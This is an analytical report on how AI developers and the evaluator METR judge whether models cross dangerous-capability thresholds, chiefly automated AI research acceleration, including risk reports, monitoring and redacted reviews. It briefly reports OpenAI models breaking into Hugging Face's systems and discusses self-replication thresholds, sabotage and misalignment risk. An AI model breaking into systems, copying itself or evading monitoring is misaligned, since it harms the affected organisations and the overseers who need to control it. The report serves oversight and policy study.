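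Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds by reviewing a risk report rather than applying a fixed list of tests. Staff write a report every three to six months, setting out the test results, the safeguards and an argument about how much risk remains. Colleagues criticise the draft, then the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway.

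Crossing a threshold used to have firmer consequences at Anthropic. Until February 2026, the company promised not to train or release a model unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low, whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or when all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

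The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to senior managers, who decide under the oversight of a board committee. The 2025 revision dropped two lower levels and stopped tracking persuasion as a category. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the revision was meant to sharpen the focus on the risks that matter most.

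Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". The company's staff run early-warning tests. A broader assessment follows and ends in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas and a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new version an improvement but considers the governance section thin because the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

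The three companies use different thresholds to define when automated AI research becomes dangerous. The Google DeepMind levels below come from the September 2025 version of its framework.

| Developer and level | What a model, or AI as a whole, would have to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the speed of AI progress |
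| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost |

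If AI tripled the pace of progress, it would probably have passed Anthropic's threshold but still be some way short of OpenAI's Critical level. So when one company announces that it has met its threshold and another does not, the reason may be that the thresholds are worded differently.

### When a developer can prove neither answer

To show that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer needs to see it perform the dangerous task, or something very close to it. Evaluators can test hacking this way by building a network and letting the model attack it. Nobody can responsibly run the full experiment for a biological weapon, so developers use substitutes such as laboratory troubleshooting questions and planning exercises.

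To show that a model has not crossed a threshold, the developer has to find a task that any dangerous model could do, watch this model fail it, and have good grounds for thinking that a better set-up would not have helped. If the model passes all of these easier substitutes for the dangerous activity, the developer has neither direct evidence of a dangerous ability nor a failure that would rule one out.

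Anthropic reached this position with Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025. In one trial, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people with only the internet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed a model to be released with ordinary safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, but it could no longer show that the model was sufficiently far away, so it released Opus 4 with the next level of protection, ASL-3. This included classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

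OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. The company had warned in June that its models were approaching the High level in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for the High level anyway.

A simple comparison of costs explains why this can be sensible. If *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* is the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* is what the safeguards cost, then acting is worthwhile when

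*p* × *L* > *C*

If the harm from a dangerous model would be 50 times the cost of safeguards, a 2% chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify them. A developer that waited for proof would act only when that chance was close to 100%. The rule is harder to apply when safeguards are expensive, because the decision then depends on whether the chance is 1% or 30%, and "cannot rule out" could describe either. Neither company said how unlikely a danger must be to count as ruled out.

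OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company concluded in August 2026, from a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent, including during training.

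OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Astra was only part of the reason, since other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems the month before. Still, this shows that a developer can delay training and devote substantial computing power to monitoring before it has proof that a model is dangerous.

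### Anthropic's February case for Opus 4.6

A model's ability to automate AI research is harder to judge than its ability in hacking or biology, because no single task amounts to doing AI research. In early 2026, Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had dealt with them.

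Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests for this ability. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. None thought that better tools and software around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

The survey can bear very little weight. Even if the 16 people were a random sample of technical staff and all answered, zero out of 16 is what one would see 5% of the time if 17% of all staff thought the opposite:

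0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05

That is only the uncertainty from the small sample. It does not include the possibility that most of the staff were wrong or understood the question differently. Respondents' estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, even though they did similar work for the same company.

The staff may still have been right, since people who work with a model every day see failures that tests miss. METR agreed with Anthropic's February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but did not agree that the report's evidence established this. Anthropic wrote on 10 February that confidently ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every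 model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its safeguards would not depend entirely on those assessments.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold, which applies to models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

### What counts as doubling

Anthropic now considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated. The acceleration test has mattered more in practice, and Anthropic rewrote it twice within five months of introducing it.

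In April it clarified that it meant twice the rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is different from twice the productivity of its researchers. Suppose developers normally use three times more computing power each year and make their methods three times more efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress would mean making two years' gains in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Researchers who worked twice as fast would probably fall short of that, because they would still share the same computers and have to wait for experiments to finish.

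In July Anthropic dealt with a less obvious problem. AI might be doing a great deal of the work while overall progress stayed level, because something else, such as the supply of chips, was slowing it down. The company decided that this would not count. In simplified form, the rule now requires

*r* ≥ 2 × the larger of *e* and *f*

where *r* is the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects, *e* is the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and *f* is the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation explains a large part of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely.

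| What happens | *e* | *f* | *r* | Doubling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady rate of progress | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Progress would have halved, but AI keeps it level | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Progress would have halved, but AI raises it by half | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | No |

In the last row, AI has tripled the rate of progress, but the threshold is still some distance away. Anthropic says this is because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a level trend may stay level. That is a fair reason for this threshold. But an organisation that wants to know how much it depends on AI, or how fast it would speed up if chips became plentiful, needs to compare *r* with *e* alone.

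None of these rates can be measured directly. *e* is what the rate would be if AI had not helped, and *r* depends on the choice of scale and starting point, as Anthropic's two very different estimates in April showed.

### August: below two, with less confidence

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company reported that early signs pointed to a speed-up of less than twofold. It was fairly sure that AI had not caused the faster progress of 2025, but it believed that its models had become a key reason the faster trend was continuing.

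The company therefore judged that the threshold had not been met, but according to SiliconANGLE, it said it was less confident of this than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, but it was not slowing development broadly.

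An estimate just under a threshold is a weak basis for a yes-or-no judgement. If the best estimate were 1.8 and could be wrong by 20% in either direction, the true value could be from about 1.4 to 2.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July. In August 2026, Anthropic admitted growing doubt about automated research but kept its answer at "not met", even though in 2025 being unable to rule out a danger in biology had been enough for it to strengthen its safeguards.

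The difference has a practical reason. ASL-3 was a set of protections that Anthropic had largely built and could switch on for one model. The measures it plans for automated research are long projects, including ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system. This system records all critical AI development and uses AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic had started some of these projects before the threshold was met, so the exact date of crossing matters less for them.

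### November: met, on expectation

Anthropic changed its assessment in the filings for its stock market flotation. In the first filing, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this judgment on its general pace and the models it expected to build, not on how its existing models had performed.

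In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, although this was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's researchers. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the other statement is about the direction of the company's research.

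The policy had always allowed for forecasts, since it counts a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect". Including expectations makes sense because a company has to forecast if it wants safeguards ready on time. Benchmark trends show how fast research was going when the company trained the models, so by the time they show a doubling, the research that caused it is months old.

But a forecast is only useful to outsiders if they can check it. Zinner notes that the filing did not name the future models or give a date or size for the expected acceleration. If progress a year from now had sped up by a factor of 1.6, outsiders could not tell whether the November judgement was wrong, early, or right about a peak that had since passed. They could at least score a forecast with a stated probability, such as a 70% chance that progress over the first half of 2027 would be at least twice the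 old rate.

The immediate consequences are also unclear. Under the policy, Anthropic must obtain a full external review if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers need to assess the report's conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. The review requirement may not apply yet if the company as a whole has met the threshold but none of its models has. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications and that more reports would follow.

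### OpenAI's count of finished tasks

OpenAI published more direct evidence in *Research acceleration* on 18 November 2026. It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

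These results come from work that researchers wanted done, so the tasks are less artificially tidy than those in most tests. The results are also more informative than an opinion about whether AI could replace a colleague. Their main weakness is that researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate rises without any change in the models if staff learn to avoid tasks that agents fail, and it understates progress if staff hand over harder tasks as models improve.

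A doubling of this success rate is also very different from a doubling of the pace of research. Suppose, generously, that all of a researcher's work consisted of such tasks, and that agents took over 46% of it and needed no supervision. The researcher would be left with 54% of the work and could get through at most

1 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 1.85

times as much. At March's 23% the limit would be 1.3. If checking an agent's work took half as long as doing it, October's limit would also fall to 1 ÷ (0.54 + 0.23), or about 1.3. The calculation leaves out the time lost on failed attempts, but it also leaves out experiments that nobody would have tried without cheap agents.

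OpenAI's figures show a fast rise over seven months and identify work that agents still mostly fail at, but they do not show whether OpenAI has met Anthropic's threshold or its own. Anthropic's November statement gave a conclusion about the most important quantity without the evidence, while OpenAI gave evidence about something narrower. It would help if each company published both a conclusion about that quantity and the evidence for it.

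### Why staff impressions are weak evidence

The February survey and the larger speed-ups Anthropic's staff reported later are reliable only if people can tell how much AI helps them. METR tested whether they can in an early 2025 trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

The trial involved 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they might have used AI mostly on easy tasks, which would have made work with AI look faster than it is. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a popular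 code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time.

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. It had in fact increased it by 19%. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' impression afterwards | 80 minutes |
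| Measured | 119 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from about 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain. It is much clearer that the programmers misjudged the effect, even after doing the work. Outsiders were no more accurate. Economists had predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

This does not show that AI slows programmers down today, because the models are long out of date and the participants knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, and by February 2026 had results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten people from the original trial were now an estimated 18% faster with AI (the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower). The 47 new participants were an estimated 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower).

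METR considered even these figures unreliable and thought the true benefit was probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing unaided. As a result, the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR decided to change the design.

METR has since turned partly to surveys. Between February and April 2026 it asked 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they use AI at work, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. A sample of 349 removes most of the chance error in Anthropic's survey of 16, but it doesn't correct a misperception that all the respondents share. If all 349 overestimated their speed by as much as the programmers did in 2025, the average would be too high by the same factor, 119 ÷ 80, or about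 1.5. That error could raise an estimate from 1.4 to 2.1, which would pass Anthropic's threshold if one mistook productivity for progress.

Simple counts of output have a similar defect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. It added that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

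The 2025 trial found a bias towards AI in one group of people using one generation of tools, so it doesn't show that staff always exaggerate. The result supports treating staff impressions as a reason to measure something, especially when a company has few other measurements left.

### Who gains from which answer

Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to care how its judgements look. A week after announcing that it had met the threshold, it filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which offered about 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion before costs.

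A company in this position has reasons both to deny and to admit that its models are becoming dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as presenting AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Investors could see news that research is about to double in speed as a reason to buy. Companies also list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. For both reasons, the November statement is weaker evidence than an admission that could only hurt the company. These incentives are also a reason not to assume that commercial pressure always leads to underestimates.

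Developers are under pressure not to judge a model dangerous, because the safeguards that follow take money and time. OpenAI said its security work after the Hugging Face incident had caused great cost and delay to its research. A developer finds it easier to admit that a model has reached a threshold if it doesn't then have to stop. Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional promise to stop may therefore have made its assessments more candid, while reducing their effect on what the company does.

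Outsiders also cannot see most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative about the company's acceleration, saying it could speed up other developers. Anthropic's own staff can partly substitute for outside scrutiny. The company must share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and it may not require them to keep quiet about safety concerns. Until July 2026, the policy promised these reports to all staff with regular clearance, but Anthropic narrowed access because the company was growing and some of the material was highly sensitive.

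Developers' behaviour is hardest to interpret when they rewrite a threshold that their models are approaching. Anthropic has several times done this or loosened the requirements attached to a threshold.

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and survive independently no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | At the level first considered, the ability did not justify them |
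| October 2024 | Full assessments come every six months instead of three | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| May 2025, eight days before Opus 4 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The main danger was many people using an unguarded model, not theft by a few employees |
| February 2026, two weeks after "increasingly difficult" | The entry-level researcher threshold gives way to a higher one | Part of a complete rewrite, which favours arguments about risk over fixed levels |
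| July 2026, one week before the date the August report covers | Level progress no longer counts, however much AI contributes | The threshold should detect runaway acceleration |

Each reason is defensible on its own. For example, Anthropic found that it had no sound way to calculate the safety margin that its first policy required between current models and a threshold, and continuing to pretend that it could would have been worse. Keeping a threshold that no longer matches the danger also means relying on an outdated assumption. The company logs its changes publicly, and it judged Opus 4.6 against the old wording before replacing that wording.

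A developer usually discovers that a definition is flawed when it has to apply it, which is also when the definition becomes burdensome, so honest revisions and convenient ones tend to come at the same time. One can instead check whether revisions make a policy stricter as well as looser. Some of Anthropic's have made its policy stricter: it added a second research threshold in March 2025, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review in April 2026, and committed in July to disclosing every redaction. But these changes mostly concern how the company reports and who may check it. The changes in the table that affected how soon a model would trigger stronger safeguards either delayed that point or left it to judgement.

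GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, takes a fairly sympathetic view of the February rewrite in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not keep. It welcomes the new risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It also worries that other developers could cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting similar reports.

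## What outside reviewers found in developers' assessments

A published risk report contains only the evidence that the developer chose to include. An outside reviewer with access to the company's files can see more, and can check whether the company described its evidence correctly, whether the conclusion follows, and whether the same evidence would support a different one. This differs from testing a model, which involves setting it tasks and scoring the results. METR both tests models and reviews reports, and since October 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

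### How a review works

The first of these was a pilot, which METR described in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. A reviewer with both versions can tell whether the redactions would mislead the public. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

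Reviewers can add their own evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it combined the company's private material with its own time-horizon measurement and early results from tests it had not released. The company reads METR's findings before publication.

The company's powers at that last stage have changed. As late as October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had worked only from the company's internal report, and they called the review relatively lightweight.

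Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced broader access for future work. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026).

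In return, METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. Without that disclosure, readers could not tell whether a review was missing its main evidence.

### May 2026: the right conclusion on poor evidence

Anthropic's February risk report put the risk of catastrophe from automated research at "very low", relying heavily on the survey of 16 staff. In May METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

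Anthropic's summary also miscounted one person's blank answer as a negative one. People who skip a question may well be unsure, so a blank is weak evidence of a "no". In a sample of 16, one answer can matter. Sixteen negative answers were still compatible with about 17% of all technical staff thinking that a model could replace an entry-level researcher. If the blank was on that question and the person would have said yes, the figure rises to about 26%.

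METR's most far-reaching criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. In principle, a company could double its pace with AI that could not replace a single researcher, and a survey about replacement would not detect this. By November, this kind of acceleration was the main question.

Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one. METR recommended a larger survey with better questions, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would show changes sooner.

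Anthropic already had some of that evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company's case relied substantially on private material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out, so the review does not show how much better the published case could have been.

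### Why a correct conclusion is not enough

Anthropic's February conclusion appears to have been correct but not justified by the evidence offered for it. This matters because better evidence came only after months of use in which Opus 4.6 caused no catastrophe, and that evidence applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By the time METR published its review in May, Anthropic had two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, both announced in April, and the experience with Opus 4.6 could not show that they were safe.

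A company can reuse its assessment method on the next model, so the quality of the method matters more than whether one answer was right. For example, a weak method and a strong one might both clear 95% of safe models, but the weak one would also clear 60% of dangerous models, compared with 5% for the strong one.

| Chance that the model is dangerous before assessment | After the weak method clears it | After the strong method clears it |
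|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 21% | 2.2% |

When dangerous models are rare, almost every model that either method clears is safe, so a run of correct conclusions is little evidence of which method the company is using. Once 30% of new models are dangerous, about one in five of the models the weak method clears will be dangerous. A company that kept the weak method because it had always been right would be assuming that dangerous models will stay rare.

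Anthropic's staff may have had better grounds for their view than the survey captured. METR criticised the published argument, and people with sound judgement can still make a poor argument. But if those grounds are never written down, nobody outside the company can check whether they still apply to the next model, and staff may not notice when they stop applying.

### August's "not yet" and the private estimate

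On 5 November, METR published its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the models covered in the report posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning while the risk is still low.

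Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report that was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

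According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A simple calculation supports this. If the true value is equally likely to be above or below 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.2, there is about a 44% chance that it is at least two. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not to near zero.

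"Not yet by a factor of 2" therefore described the central estimate fairly but didn't convey the uncertainty well. Someone deciding whether to prepare for faster progress would act differently on a 40% chance than on a plain "not yet". Anthropic did say publicly that it had become less confident about the threshold, but readers could not have guessed how close the estimate was.

Nobody had required an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request one.

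### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day in November, METR published a much larger study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used in training. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that Anthropic did not give them unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models.

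METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
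| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in nearly two. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores. Other choices, such as which models to include, widen the range to 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

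Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single leap with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. That would be much less worrying, because a single leap does not imply that progress will also be fast next year.

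Outsiders can test part of this using the chart METR published. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the website LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart with different trend lines and agreed that a leap alone does not fit, but found that a leap followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted quite well. Outsiders can therefore confirm from the public data that progress sped up, but they cannot tell whether the lasting rate is nearer 1.6 or 1.9 times the earlier one.

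The finding surprised many people, apparently including METR. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This slightly supports the estimate, since the reviewers were not confirming what they already believed. However, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in a system card about six weeks earlier.

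### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

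Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra calculates how much AI would have to help researchers for the pace to double. In the previous section's example, doubling the pace turned a ninefold yearly gain into an 81-fold one. If computing power still grows only threefold, better methods must supply a factor of 27 instead of the usual 3. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods have to improve three times as fast.

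Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power and labour matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery takes a ninefold (3 × 3) increase in effective labour. Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

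The match is less reassuring than it looks, because METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". AI might still make everyone ten times as productive while people direct the work, but that would be a very large effect. One could equally conclude that something besides AI caused more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

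Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes the computing power used for experiments, which is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. In the model he uses,

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45

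If labour and computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in software progress, measured in logarithms, and computing power for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% would give AI's labour a share of about 44%. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is under half.

His argument shows that Anthropic had reason to buy more computing power, but he has no figures showing that it did. Whether to credit AI with the extra computing power is also partly a matter of definition, since he argues that AI made it worth buying. The distinction still matters for policy, because if experiments need that computing power, governments could slow the acceleration by limiting computing power, as Tadepalli favours. METR may have seen data that counter his argument, but Cotra says Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

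### What Anthropic redacted, and why

Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year. This finding is important for judging whether progress will become much faster, but readers have to take it largely on trust because the details were removed.

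Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains in general terms why the company withholds information. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. For the November study, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because if Anthropic has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them could worsen the danger that METR was investigating. But the same redactions protect the company's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell the two motives apart.

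The subject of a review seems to affect redactions more than the company's formal powers do. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed the review of its misalignment section, but it removed nothing. Four companies took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the danger of AI agents operating inside the companies without permission, and METR noted every redaction that was important to its conclusions. How a company improves its models, and how fast, is much closer to a trade secret than either of these subjects.

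METR tried to reduce the effect of the redactions by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It listed reasons why the true acceleration might be higher or lower than its estimate, and admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Readers can see where evidence was withheld, but not what it contained. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent reviewer might have reached a different estimate from the same files.

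Redaction does not always make a risk look smaller. Here, the redactions leave the public with a striking conclusion but without most of the evidence that would support or weaken it. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's findings, but its agreement adds little support because the company supplied the data and was about to sell shares.

### How independent the reviewers are

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR says OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also provided access and free use. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had that person's work checked by a colleague without the conflict.

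Few people have the skills for such reviews, and the companies under review want to hire them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

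Gyges wrote in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the threshold had been crossed and disclosed how much the company had redacted. Those actions show that METR does not simply approve what it receives. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR could report this but could not insist on the check. It also notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

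Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. More reviewers would help, but they would face the same limits if each company chose its own reviewers and decided what they could publish. Outsiders also cannot repeat an analysis without seeing the data. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

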